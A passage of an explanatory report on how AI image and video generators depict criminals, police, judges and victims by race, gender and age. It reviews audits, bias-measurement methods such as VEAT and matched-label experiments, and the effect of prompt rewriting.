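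The most persistent stereotype is that terrorists are Middle Eastern. Porikli and Porikli write that over 90% of the terrorists from both models were Middle Eastern, but their tables give 98% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 67% for Flux-1, with the other 33% white. The tables are more likely to be right, since they give a full breakdown. Even 67% is a very strong default for a model that otherwise draws mostly white people. All the terrorists were men. Raters classed 44% of Stable Diffusion's terrorists and half of Flux-1's as seniors, which doesn't match the usual image of a young militant. Few other audits of offenders report age.

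### DALL-E 3's white criminals

The sharpest contrast with the early Stable Diffusion results comes from DALL-E 3, a closed model that OpenAI released in late 2023. In *Unveiling Bias*, Cordero, Zhao and colleagues generated 100 images with the prompt "Show me a picture of a criminal", and one researcher labelled them. White people made up 68.4%, Asian people 14.3%, and Black and Latino people 5.1% each. Men made up 93.9%. These percentages are consistent with 98 usable images, which would mean that five showed a Black person.

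Cordero and colleagues conclude that the shares of white and male criminals in the images are close to reality and that Black people are under-represented by 21 points. However, they used different kinds of benchmark for gender and race. Their figure for men, 93.3%, matches prison populations, but their figures for race, 69.9% white and 26.1% Black, resemble arrest statistics, which count Hispanic people within the racial groups. White criminals would be over-represented by about 38 points if the paper had used prison figures throughout, and men by 21 points if it had used 2024 arrest figures throughout. Black people would be under-represented in both cases.

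The paper also reports identical race and gender figures for the model's images of "maid" and "mechanic". That is very unlikely for two separate sets of 100 images, so one row is probably a copying error. The "criminal" row shows no sign of such an error, but a second rater or a repeat of the test would help check its figures.

Cordero and colleagues suspect that OpenAI built the model to avoid the most harmful stereotypes. Their results for character traits fit this, since 93% of "corrupt" people and 92% of "unethical" people were white. But Black people made up only 7% of all 2,800 images in the study, so the 5% for "criminal" is hardly lower than usual for DALL-E 3. The finding to explain is therefore that the word "criminal" did not raise the Black share, whereas crime words seem to have raised it in older Stable Diffusion models. OpenAI's software also rewrites prompts before DALL-E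 3 generates an image, so the test measured the model and the rewriting together.

### Why the audits disagree

| Audit | Generator | Prompt | Images | Rater | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | Stable Diffusion, 2022 | "a thug" | 100 | The team's description | Dark skin, stereotypically Black features; no count |
| Bloomberg | Stable Diffusion, 2023 | "inmate" | 300 | Colour software | Over 80% darker-skinned |
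| Schneider and Hagendorff | Ten Stable Diffusion models, 2024 | Gang violence | 20 per prompt and model | DeepFace | 24.5% Black on average; 0.42% in SD3 |
| Porikli and Porikli | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux-1, 2025 | Negative actions | Over 50 per topic | Several people | 45% Black; 15% Black |
| Cordero and colleagues | DALL-E 3 | "a criminal" | 100 | One person | 5.1% Black, 68.4% white |
| Ding and colleagues | SDXL 1.0, 2026 | "an inmate" | One composite | Colour and face software | Man, Monk tone 8 |

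Differences between the models are the best-supported explanation for the varying results. Schneider and Hagendorff used the same prompts and software for all ten models, and SD3's results still differed greatly from the average. Porikli and Porikli found a similar contrast between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux-1. Some versions of Stable Diffusion do tend to draw criminals as Black, but the pattern therefore can't be generalized to all AI image models.

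Wording probably matters too, but its effect is harder to isolate because nobody in these studies gave the same crime word to both Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 3. "Inmate" means someone in prison, while "criminal" could equally mean a cartoon burglar or a mobster in a suit. "Thug" and "gang" have stronger racial associations in American English than "criminal" does. When auditors reused a word within the Stable Diffusion family, the results were consistent. "Inmate" produced dark-skinned people both in Bloomberg's test and with SDXL, and "terrorist" produced similar men in 2022, 2023 and 2025.

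Sample size explains little of the conflict. Five Black people in 98 images is compatible with a true rate of roughly 2% to 11%, which is far below the US crime benchmarks. Small samples are a bigger problem for the individual gang-violence prompts, each of which Schneider and Hagendorff ran only 20 times per model.

Differences between raters exaggerate the gap between the numbers. Bloomberg's "darker-skinned" group can include Latino, South Asian and Middle Eastern people as well as Black people, so its 83% is not comparable to DALL-E 3's 5%. It is better compared with the 32% of DALL-E 3's criminals whom the researcher did not label white. That still leaves a gap of about 50 points, which is too large to attribute to differences in how people and software classify faces.

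### Newer systems and neutral prompts

Auditors have tested some more recent commercial systems, but with prompts unrelated to crime. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image in the versions available on January 28, 2026. Each model generated 400 photorealistic images for each of four prompts: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone". DeepFace classified 96.9% of GPT Image's people and 95.9% of Gemini's as white. It classified none of Gemini's 1,600 people as Black.

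Men made up 70.6% of the people GPT Image depicted but only 6.3% of those Gemini depicted. The people also looked young, with an average estimated age of 32 for GPT Image and 27 for Gemini. Near-synonyms produced very different results in GPT Image, where 99% of the people were men for "a human being" and 27.5% for "someone". If such a small change in wording can reverse the gender default, results for "a criminal" may be a poor guide to results for "someone who committed a crime".

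Balestri also measured skin colour, correcting for lighting, and found that the people in Gemini's images were darker on average than those in GPT Image's, even though the share of white people was nearly identical. Make-up may explain part of the difference, since blush on women's cheeks shifts the measured colour.

Mucher and colleagues used prompts that named occupations, places and surnames, and found a similar lack of Black people in Imagen 4 Fast. Their software classified the person as Black in only 172 of the model's 15,000 images. Imagen 4 Fast and Flux Schnell, a fast version of Flux, drew more white people than expected from census figures, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo drew fewer. The paper reports no results for crime roles.

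A mostly white default for "a person" does not show how these systems would draw a criminal. Results from DALL-E 3 suggest that the criminals could also be mostly white. Results from Flux-1 suggest otherwise, because the people it drew were nearly all white for most topics but two-thirds Middle Eastern for "terrorist". To find out, an auditor would have to run a neutral prompt and a crime prompt on the same system and compare the results. As of early December 2026, no prompt audit appears to have published counts of offenders, officers or victims for an image generator released in 2026.

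### Police officers, guards and judges

None of these audits reports a count for "a police officer". The nearest prompt is "a security guard" in Ding and colleagues' test of SDXL, which produced a man with a Monk tone of 6, two or three shades lighter than the six criminal portraits. SDXL may draw people who enforce rules as lighter than criminals, but the evidence is one composite of a private guard, with the same tone as "a janitor" and "a farmer".

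The evidence on judges is better. Women made up about 3% of Bloomberg's 300 generated judges, compared with 34% of real US judges, so the images greatly exaggerated a real imbalance. Most of the generated judges were lighter-skinned men. SDXL's composite judge was also a man, and the software scored his expression as 99% happy. Judges are a poor stand-in for police officers, though, because Stable Diffusion drew people in high-paid professions, including judges, as mostly male and light-skinned.

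Large occupation audits may well include police officers. They can support averages over many occupations, but they often have too few images of any single job to establish a default for police. In Mucher and colleagues' list of earlier audits, the one with the most prompts, 1,016, used only six images for each. If a generator matched the real share of men among local US officers, which Goodison put at 86.5%, all six images would still show men about 42% of the time, so an all-male set would not be evidence of a skew.

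Dohmen's (2025) thesis, *Digital Blue*, compared what people and two chatbots, GPT-4 and Gemini, wrote about police officers. It found that the chatbots were often more critical on trust and authority. The study involved no images, so it provides no evidence about how image generators depict officers.

### Crime victims

For victims, there is no close substitute for a direct audit. Wilson and colleagues' list includes the label "was raped previously", but the paper pools those images with gang members and drug dealers in its "Other" group. Its published averages therefore mix victims with offenders. The gang-violence pictures must also include some victims, and DeepFace counted them together with the attackers.

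Of the six composite portraits that Ding and colleagues class as marginalised, which include a refugee and a homeless person, only "an orphan" came out as female. They connect this to a stereotype of women as vulnerable and in need of protection. If generators apply that stereotype to crime, they would draw too many female victims, since US victims of violence are almost evenly split between men and women. The orphan portrait is only weak evidence of this, because an orphan is not a crime victim and none of these studies tested whether generators apply the stereotype to crime.

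Wilson and colleagues planned to release their code and data, which could allow someone to separate the images of rape survivors from the rest. This subset would have 50 images per model, showing victims of a single crime posed in daylight against a neutral background. It would not show whom a generator draws when a user asks for the victim of a robbery or a shooting.

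## Audits of video generators

Researchers have tested video generators much less than image generators. As of early December 2026, no published audit appears to have counted the offenders, officers or victims in generated video. The existing studies mostly use occupations, and most tested versions of Sora, a video generator that OpenAI has since withdrawn.

### What video adds

Unlike a portrait, a video of "a robbery in a corner shop" needs at least two people, and the generator has to make one of them the robber. It could show equal numbers of Black and white people overall and still make most of the robbers Black and most of the shopkeepers white. Counting faces would miss this, so an audit would have to record each person's role along with their perceived race.

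Existing scoring methods don't record who plays which role. In *FAIRT2V*, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2026) point out that labels based on single frames are unreliable because people in a video may leave and return, or appear only briefly in the background. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each whole clip as "female", "male", "both" or "unknown". A clip labelled "both" counts once for each gender, so a hundred clips of a man attacking a woman would be scored as perfectly balanced.

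Sound can also convey a stereotype. Sora 2 generates dialogue and sound effects, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), and an accent can suggest where a masked robber comes from. Video can imitate bodycam or security footage, which viewers tend to treat as evidence. Fake arrest videos already circulate online. Grainy, badly lit footage would make perceived race harder to rate. The published audits appear to have tested neither accents nor this style of footage.

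### How VEAT measures associations

The most detailed study of Sora is *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (Sun, Saxon and colleagues, 2026). Its method, the Video Embedding Association Test (VEAT), derives from the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair, say, names with pleasant or unpleasant words. Researchers adapted that test to software by replacing reaction times with a measure of how close the numbers representing a name are to those representing words like "pleasure" or "filth". Others extended it to images, and VEAT extends it to video.

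The team used the original Sora to make 3,660 five-second clips, in 122 sets of 30. CLIP turned 20 frames from each clip into lists of numbers, which the team averaged into one list per clip. To compare white and Black people, they generated clips of both groups, along with reference clips for ten pleasant and ten unpleasant words. Each clip E of a person then gets a score:

s(E) = average similarity of E to the pleasant clips − average similarity of E to the unpleasant clips

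The effect size compares the two groups' scores:

d = (average s for white people − average s for Black people) / standard deviation of s across both groups

Suppose there are only four clips. One clip of a white person has an average similarity of 0.517 to the pleasant clips and 0.500 to the unpleasant ones, so its score is 0.017. The other clip of a white person scores 0.009, and the two clips of Black people score 0.011 and 0.003. The group averages are 0.013 and 0.007, a difference of 0.006. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.005, so d = 0.006 / 0.005 = 1.2.

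By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. This version of d can't exceed 2 when the groups are the same size, because a wider gap between them also raises the standard deviation.

### What Sora associated with race and gender

| Closer to pleasant | Closer to unpleasant | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | Insects | 1.54 |
| Musical instruments | Weapons | 1.18 |
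| White people | Black people | 1.13 |
| People with typically white names | People with typically Black names | 1.04 |
| Women | Men | 1.07 |
| White men | Black men | 1.41 |
| White women | White men | 1.15 |
| Black women | White men | 1.35 |
| Black women | White women | 0.24 (not significant) |

The gap in pleasant associations between white and Black people was almost as large as the gap between instruments and weapons. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a random clip of a white person would score higher than one of a Black person about five times in six. The racial gap was largest among men, and Black men had the least pleasant associations of the four groups.

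These prompts named the person's race or gender, or used a name that implied it, so the results do not show demographic defaults. The prompts have some connection with crime because the ten unpleasant words include "murder" and "abuse", with three clips for each word. But Sun and colleagues used these clips only as references and did not report who appears in them.

The people shown in the reference clips also affect the main result, because CLIP's numbers reflect everything visible in a frame. If Sora mostly drew white people for "friend" and "love", clips of white faces would be closer to those clips simply because the people look alike. Clips of darker faces could also be closer to dark scenes for "death" or "grief". The effect of 1.13 may partly reflect the cast and lighting of the reference clips rather than an unfavourable depiction of Black people.

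The team's check against human ratings doesn't resolve this. VEAT's scores for ten subjects correlated strongly with how pleasant people found them (r = 0.91). But five of the subjects were very pleasant, such as lakes and rainbows, and five were very unpleasant, such as war and garbage dumps, so any method that can tell the two groups apart would get a high correlation.

The tests of 17 occupations and seven academic awards do concern defaults, because the prompts asked for a face on a grey background without naming race or gender. The team compared the results with clips of white and Black people, and of men and women. Across occupations, the effect sizes (d) closely followed the share of real workers who are men (r = 0.93) or white (r = 0.83). The jobs therefore ranked in roughly the same order as in the real workforce, but the correlations don't show whether Sora exaggerated the differences,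 because d can't be converted into a percentage of people.

The occupation closest to policing was "security guard", one of five jobs that the team classed as Black-associated, along with janitor, postal worker, bus driver and cashier. All five leaned toward white people, with an average d of 0.27, compared with 0.93 for jobs such as lawyer and engineer. For security guards, a slight lean toward white people is not clearly a skew, since 55% of US security guards are white and 27.5% are Black.

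Uniforms would be a problem for any VEAT test of police officers. The test found almost no gender effect for "doctor" (−0.04), although human raters saw men in more than 27 of the 30 clips. The doctors' clothing apparently masked the difference. The effect rose above 0.8 when the team used clips of male and female doctors as references. A test of police officers would likewise need clips of male and female officers, or Black and white officers, as references.

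### When an instruction to avoid stereotypes backfired

Sun and colleagues then added a sentence to the occupation and award prompts: "Please ensure that your output is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes." A second version used "response" instead of "output". For awards, only the "output" version significantly reduced the association with white people.

The added sentence shifted results toward women and Black people regardless of where they started. This brought jobs that leaned male or white closer to neutral, but it strengthened the existing female lean for nurses and elementary school teachers. The gender score for the Nobel Peace Prize went from −0.10 to −0.23 or −0.26, where negative values mean closer to women.

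Depictions of janitors, postal workers and security guards went from leaning slightly white to leaning Black. The paper describes this as Black-associated jobs becoming even more associated with Black people, but a shift from one side to the other is better described as overshoot. The new lean matches neither an equal split nor the real workforce, which is mostly white in all three jobs.

If the sentence had the same effect on "a burglar", it would produce more Black burglars even where the default already over-represented Black people. Nobody appears to have tested this.

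In an earlier test, Nadeem, Sohail and colleagues (2025) gave Sora 12 prompts, ten times each, for *Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models*. When they added "It could be male or female" to a prompt for a CEO, all ten clips still showed men, but naming the gender outright worked.

### WIRED's test of Sora

For WIRED's *OpenAI’s Sora Is Plagued by Sexist, Racist, and Ableist Biases* (2025), reporters generated 250 videos by running 25 prompts ten times each. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1000* incorrectly lists 250 as the number of prompts.

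All ten flight attendants were women, and none of the pilots were. The CEOs, college professors, and political and religious leaders were all men. Skin tone varied more, and half of the political leaders had darker skin. But with ten clips, five darker-skinned leaders are compatible with a true rate of about 19% to 81%. The all-male and all-female results are more reliable, particularly because they recur across so many jobs.

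Sora sometimes got race wrong even when the prompt specified it. Four of the ten videos for "A white person running" showed a Black runner in white clothes. Sora also often showed walkers and runners from behind, in silhouette or only as a pair of legs, and some researchers suspected this was a deliberate way to avoid bias. If most offenders' faces are hidden, the few visible ones may not be typical, so a crime audit should report how many people the raters could not classify.

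An OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that the company studies how to change its training data and adjust users' prompts to make videos less biased, but gave no details. As with DALL-E 3, the results may therefore reflect prompt rewriting as well as the model.

### Veo, Seedance and Open-Sora

Defaults can also differ by where a model was developed. Hua, Wang and colleagues (2025) built *VABench* to test how well generators match sound to video. While looking through the results, they noticed that Google's Veo 3 mostly generated people with Caucasian features and that Seedance, from a Chinese developer, tended to generate people who looked Asian. They suspect that each company's training data over-represents people from its own region. They did not count the people, and they used the cheaper versions, Veo 3 Fast and Seedance 1.0 Lite.

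If the pattern holds, Seedance might make most people look Asian, so an Asian-looking robber in one of its videos would not show that the model links Asian people with crime.

Zhong and colleagues tested Open-Sora, an open model separate from OpenAI's Sora, for gender bias in its depictions of CEOs, doctors, nurses and teachers. They argue that the bias comes mainly from the text encoder, because its numerical representations of gender-neutral prompts leaned toward the gender that appeared in the videos. Their fix, FAIRT2V, shifts those representations away from the favoured gender during the early steps of generation, when the person's identity takes shape, and then restores the originals.

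The gender bias score is 0 for an equal split of men and women and about 0.216 if everyone has the same gender. By human labels, CEOs scored 0.216 without a fix because every CEO was a man. FAIRT2V lowered this to 0.045, or roughly a 78:22 split. A simpler method, which adds "male person" or "female person" to the prompt at random, lowered it to 0.003, or about 58:42, but the videos looked worse.

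The score measures the size of a gender imbalance but not its direction, so 78% men and 78% women get the same value, and it can't show whether a fix has overcorrected. When the team applied their fix through T5, another text encoder, the average score for CEOs and doctors was 0.122, almost the same as with no fix. They call this severe over-debiasing, but a fix that did nothing would produce about the same score.

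Zhong and colleagues also report that the simpler method over-corrected "teacher", which was already nearly balanced. Its score rose from 0.007 to 0.036 by the software's labels but fell from 0.009 to 0.002 by human labels, so the apparent over-correction may be a labelling error.

### Scenes with two people

The newest study, *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to addressing who plays which role. The team took scenes from BBG, an existing test of bias in AI-written stories. Each scene involves two people and gives one of them a trait or an outcome without specifying which. In one, an optometrist and a truck driver help with a church fundraiser, and one of them is useless. The team used three such scenes to generate a total of 24 videos with Sora 2 Pro and a preview version of Veo 3.1.

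Veo and Sora both mostly depicted the younger of two job candidates as the creative one. Veo depicted the truck driver as the incompetent one in all four of its videos, once adding canned laughter after the driver failed, while Sora did so in half of its videos. In a scene with a blind person and a nurse, seven of the eight videos depicted the nurse as the dependent one, contrary to the stereotype. The results are too few and too mixed to show a general tendency.

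A larger test compared still images from four OpenAI and Google models and found stereotyped results 18 percentage points more common in four-panel comics than in photographs. Park and colleagues conclude that narrative formats amplify stereotypes. Their published rates average about 26% stereotyped and 11% counter-stereotyped for photographs, against 44% and 37% for comics, with the rest neutral. Comics therefore produced fewer neutral results, but stereotyped results made up a smaller share of the non-neutral ones. Video may also produce fewer neutral depictions of crime, since a scene of an attack needs an attacker.

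### From occupations to offenders

| Study | Model | Published | Closest prompt to crime or policing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadeem and colleagues | Sora | January 2025 | None |
| WIRED | Sora | March 2025 | None reported |
| Hua and colleagues | Veo 3 Fast, Seedance 1.0 Lite and others | 2025 | No crime category |
| Zhong and colleagues | Open-Sora | January 2026 | None |
| Sun and colleagues | Original Sora | 2026 | "Security guard"; "murder" and "abuse" as reference clips |
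| Park and colleagues | Sora 2 Pro, Veo 3.1 preview | August 2026 | None in the video test |

None of these models has been tested to see whether results for occupations carry over to offenders. In still images, Flux-1 mostly defaulted to white people, but not for terrorists. A video model could likewise match workforce figures for lawyers and janitors but still depict robbers in a strongly stereotyped way.

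It is also too late to run the missing test on the Sora versions in these studies. OpenAI withdrew the first generation for US users on March 13, 2026, according to *Sora 1 Sunset for US users on March 13, 2026*. It closed the Sora website and app on April 26 and scheduled the end of developer access for September 24, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reports that the company now plans to bring Sora back, but a revived version could have different defaults.

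## Experiments that change one label and hold the rest fixed

Stable Diffusion XL's composite felon had dark skin, but its street vendor was just as dark, so those portraits can't show whether the word "felon" itself darkens a face. A matched experiment can. The tester uses the same face or the same prompt twice and changes one label, for example from "without a criminal record" to "with a criminal record". If y is something measurable in the picture, such as skin lightness, then

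effect of the label = average over all faces of [y(criminal version) − y(innocent version)]

This method needs no official figures, because the innocent version of each face is the benchmark for the criminal one. It also removes a problem with ordinary photographs. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* that race in real pictures tends to vary along with clothing, background and lighting, so a model that reacts to a hoodie can appear to react to race.

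The same prompt gives a different picture each time, so a good matched experiment also compares pictures that have the same label. Matched experiments show how a label changes a picture, but not how often a generator draws a Black or white criminal when the prompt doesn't specify race.

### Faces altered to suggest a criminal record

Physiognomy is the discredited practice of reading character from a face. Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Physiognomy Revisited*, tested whether image models alter a face in consistent ways when a user asks for someone who looks like a criminal. They used OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini ("GPT" below) and Google's gemini-2.5-flash-image, mainly between December 15, 2025 and January 5, 2026. When they informally repeated some requests as late as August 31, 2026, the models complied and refused in much the same way.

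Most of the study concerns race and sexual orientation. The team started with 1,002 AI-generated faces and prompted the models to make each person look, for example, Hispanic and gay. For the crime experiments, they replaced "gay" and "straight" with labels about a criminal record but still named a race (Hispanic, Asian, Black or white) in every prompt.

The team reports its main results for two prompts. In one, it asks the model to make the person look "with a criminal record" or "without a criminal record", and forbids text, signs, placards and anything resembling a mugshot. In the other, it asks the model to make the person look like a thriller character who turns out at the end to be innocent or to have a criminal record.

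For a separability test, the team trained an image classifier to tell the criminal versions from the innocent ones, then checked it on a balanced set of test images. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so accuracy well above that means the label made some visible difference. As a control, they trained a classifier to tell one half of the innocent images from the other half, and did the same with the criminal images. The table includes results for an earlier version of the first prompt, which didn't ban mugshots, and for Qwen, an open-weight model.

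| Prompt | Model | Criminal vs innocent | Innocent vs innocent | Criminal vs criminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal record, mugshots banned | GPT | 85.8% (± 9.5) | 46.7% | 51.1% |
| Criminal record, mugshots banned | Gemini | 76.9% (± 11.8) | 46.1% | 42.7% |
| Thriller character | GPT | 87.2% (± 11.8) | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Thriller character | Gemini | 70.7% (± 11.3) | 48.3% | 52.3% |
| Thriller character | Qwen | 60.8% (± 8.3) | 44.4% | 47.8% |
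| Criminal record, no ban | GPT | 97.3% (± 3.3) | 43.8% | 49.0% |
| Criminal record, no ban | Gemini | 82.8% (± 3.7) | 53.7% | 50.3% |
| Criminal record, no ban | Qwen | 54.2% (± 12.6) | 48.9% | 49.4% |

The margins come from only three runs of each test, and some are wide, but the classifier's accuracy is consistent with guessing on every control and clearly above it for GPT and Gemini on both main prompts. The classifier could barely tell Qwen's images of criminals from its images of innocent people, although it separated Qwen's "gay" and "straight" images with 90% accuracy. So a model can respond strongly to one stereotype and hardly at all to another.

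A classifier could reach 86% accuracy even if 28% of the criminal versions looked exactly like innocent ones. Suppose the other 72% showed a neck tattoo and none of the innocent versions did. A classifier that relied only on the tattoo would get all the innocent images and 72% of the criminal ones right, which averages to 86%.

In the thriller, the classifier could tell GPT's two characters apart 87% of the time, which is a little surprising. A character whose record comes out only at the end shouldn't look guilty from the start, so a careful illustrator would have reason to draw both alike.

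### Mugshots, placards and uneven refusals

The team inspected the images behind GPT's 97% under the earlier prompt and found that the criminal versions consistently included mugshot backgrounds, booking placards and identifying text. One placard read "POLICE DEPT 865177". A classifier can detect a placard without using the face, which explains the near-perfect result and is why the team added the ban.

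With props banned, accuracy fell by about 11 points for GPT and 6 for Gemini, though Gemini's drop is well within the margin of error. Datta and colleagues don't report how often props appeared despite the ban, so some images may still have contained them. The thriller prompt, as published, contains no ban, so its results could also partly reflect props.

Under the earlier prompt, GPT refused 79.3% of requests to make a person look like a Black person with a criminal record, compared with 17.3% for a Black person without one. The criminal label raised the refusal rate for every race, but most sharply for Black people. This larger increase may be a safeguard against the stereotype that links Black people with crime.

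Refusals also damage the matched design. At those rates, about four innocent versions of Black faces remained for every criminal one, so the two sets no longer showed the same people. Unless the team rebalanced them by race, which the paper doesn't mention, a classifier could have gained accuracy just by guessing that Black faces were innocent. The refusals are probably also why the criminal-versus-criminal control for GPT has a margin of 40 points under this prompt.

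Both models complied with over 97% of requests under the two main prompts, which largely removes this problem. The high compliance also suggests that GPT's safeguard depended heavily on wording, because the prompts still asked it to make someone look like a person with a criminal record. Perhaps the ban on mugshots made the request seem less harmful, but the team did not test why refusals fell.

Refusals depend on the label as well as the race. In the sexual-orientation experiments, GPT refused requests for Asian and Hispanic people more often than requests for Black or white people. It also sometimes refused a request and then accepted it on another try, so a single refusal is weak evidence of a rule. Gemini was more consistent.

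Prompt audits that count faces can miss refusals if they report only the images they received. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) found that policing and crime were among the topics most affected by refusals from OpenAI's GPT-Image, along with immigration and politics. Models that read photographs can also refuse at different rates for different groups. In *VISTA* (2026), Qwen2-VL refused 51% of the time for Asian people and 35% for Black people, while four of the six models tested refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group.

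### Were the criminal versions darker?

Separability shows that the images differ, but nobody can tell from these results whether the difference lies in skin tone, expression, clothing, lighting or background. Datta and colleagues report no skin-tone measurements for the crime images, and they chose not to have people judge criminality from faces because that would repeat the practice they criticise.

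They did check for such explanations in the "gay" and "straight" images. A classifier that saw only the cropped faces still reached 85% accuracy, and accuracy was 72% among faces with fairly neutral expressions. They did not repeat these checks on the crime images, where a scowl or a hoodie seems at least as likely an explanation.

A test of other editing software shows why it would be risky to assume that edits darken skin. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight editors (FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit) on 84 portraits, using 20 prompts about jobs, disability, ageing and similar subjects. No prompt asked for a change in skin colour, but software raters rated the skin as lighter in 62–71% of the results. The rate was 72–75% for Black and Indian people and 44% for white people. Human raters found the same racial disparity,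 but their average scores showed only about a third as much lightening.

An editor with this tendency might lighten both versions of a Black face, but lighten the criminal one less. The criminal version would then be lighter than the original photograph but darker than the innocent version, and only the comparison between the two edited versions isolates the effect of the label. Anyone with the paired images could measure that difference.

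The crime experiments also used only synthetic starting faces, because the team had ethical concerns about altering images of real people in this way. A small check with 100 real faces covered only race and sexual orientation, so how these models would alter a real person's photograph to suggest a criminal record is still untested.

### Apparent age when only the race changes

Adultification is the tendency to see Black children as older and less innocent than white children of the same age. Research on people has linked it to harsher treatment in schools and by police. Castleman and Korolova (2025), in *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, tested whether image generators show a similar bias. Their prompts described a girl in a dress, aged 10, 14 or 18. At each age, the prompts differed only in whether they called her "Black" or "White". For each age and race, they made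 60 images per model, and six US adults estimated the age of the person in each image. They ran the experiments between November 2024 and April 2025.

The table gives the average estimated age of the Black girls minus that of the white girls, in years. An asterisk marks differences that were statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Age in prompt | Meta's generator | Playground v2.5 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | FLUX.1-dev |
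|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.4 | +0.2 | −1.2* | −0.4 |
| 14 | +1.2* | +0.8 | −0.5 | −2.7 |
| 18 | +2.2* | +3.5* | +2.5* | −0.5 |

Raters also judged the Black girls' clothing more revealing in Playground's images at every age and in Meta's at age 10. There was no significant difference for the other two models.

Castleman and Korolova conclude that Meta's generator and Playground show adultification bias and that Stable Diffusion and FLUX do not. For age alone, Stable Diffusion is better described as inconsistent than unbiased, because its gap at 18 is slightly larger than Meta's and its results change direction with the age in the prompt.

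The raters may have had the same bias, since people tend to overestimate Black children's ages. But that bias would push all the gaps upward, and it can't easily explain why Stable Diffusion's Black 10-year-olds looked younger than its white ones. At least part of the variation between models must come from the images.

The image tests included no crime prompts and no boys. If the pattern carried over to those cases, a Black teenage suspect could look like an adult in the image even though the prompt gave the right age, and an audit that counted only race and gender would not detect the error.

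### Requests that contradict a stereotype

Matched prompts can also test whether naming a person's appearance overrides a default. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,831 sets of three prompts. Each set describes one scene without the attribute, then with the stereotyped attribute, then with its opposite. For example, one set describes a sprinter whose race is not given, then a Black sprinter, then a white sprinter.

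In scenes where all three of Qwen-Image's neutral pictures showed the stereotype, the model followed 97% of requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for the opposite. It drew the stereotype in 31% of the pictures that should have shown the opposite. When prompted for "a woman mover helping with relocation", it drew a man in every sampled picture.

These rates don't describe ordinary prompts, because the team started with 4,705 candidate scenes and kept only those that leaned toward a stereotype in Qwen-Image. The comparison within each scene is more informative. Stable Diffusion 3 showed the same asymmetry. The benchmark gives some reason to doubt that adding "white" or "woman" to a prompt for a burglar will always work, though it is not specifically about crime.

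### Matched pictures of ambiguous scenes

An earlier experiment kept the question fixed and changed the person in the picture. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2024) tested software that reads images rather than generates them. Fraser and Kiritchenko used the image generator Midjourney, versions 4 and 5, to make near-identical pictures of a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman in each of 50 scenes.

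Ten of the scenes could suggest a crime. The researchers asked four vision-language models from 2023 (LLaVA, mPLUG-Owl, InstructBLIP and miniGPT-4), for example, whether a person running down a street was a jogger or a criminal, or whether someone outside a window was a homeowner or a burglar. An innocent answer scored 1, a criminal answer −1 and anything else 0.

None of the four models showed a statistically significant difference between Black and white people. The same study found racial differences in two models' answers about social status, so its method could detect bias. But it used only ten scenes. If a model called only the Black man a burglar in one scene, all three times it was asked, and otherwise treated everyone alike, the average for Black people would fall by just 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1.

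Open-ended questions gave a less reassuring result. When the models wrote descriptions and stories about a person in an orange jumpsuit, all four associated the Black man with crime or prison, three did so for the white man, and none did for the white woman. mPLUG-Owl also described guns that weren't there in two scenes with Black people. There were exceptions, such as miniGPT-4's stories about a ski mask, in which only the white man was a criminal. Since the researchers searched many words for differences between groups, some of these associations may be due to chance.

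Later tests with matched pictures also gave mixed results. Chen and colleagues edited only the faces in real photographs and asked five newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which of two people a user would feel more comfortable approaching. The models tended to choose women over men, but their ranking of racial groups varied.

*When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (Azizi, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) reused the 2024 pictures to test SteerViT, a model that highlights the part of an image matching a phrase. Crime words made it select a Black person 5 percentage points more often than job words did. On real photographs the difference was 2.6 points. SteerViT must highlight something, even when a user asks for "the criminal" in a picture with no evidence of a crime. On another set of matched faces, SteerViT's difference was 9.2 points, while four other models showed essentially none.

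## Controlled tests of prompt rewriting and diversity injection

The criminals DALL-E 3 generated for Cordero and colleagues were mostly white, which could be due to the model, OpenAI's prompt rewriting or both. In prompt rewriting, software changes a user's prompt before it reaches the generator, often without showing the change. Diversity injection is rewriting that adds words for race, gender or similar traits to vary the people shown. Both can change who appears without retraining the generator, but the generator may still have a skew that no longer appears in the pictures.

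### How a rewriter changes a prompt

Suppose a user enters "a burglar climbing through a window". A language model, separate from the image generator, receives this text along with the company's standing instructions, called a system prompt. It checks whether the scene contains a person and whether the user has specified that person's race, gender or age. If a trait is missing, the software chooses one, at random or from a quota, and adds it to the text, which might become "a burglar, a white man in his fifties, climbing through a window". The image generator receives only the new text and handles it like any other prompt.

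The generator itself stays the same. If the original wording reached it, it would produce the same mix of burglars as before.

*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* covers DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5, whose rewriters also expand or translate prompts. Users typically can't turn the rewriting off. Developers can read the revised text through the companies' APIs, but people using the websites can't. Users can also add diversity terms themselves in a counter-prompt, as some journalists have done.

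### What happens to the prompts a rewriter misses

Suppose a generator gives 80% of its offenders dark skin by default, and a company wants a third. Its rewriter recognises half of the prompts and meets the target on those. The overall share is

share = r × t + (1 − r) × d,

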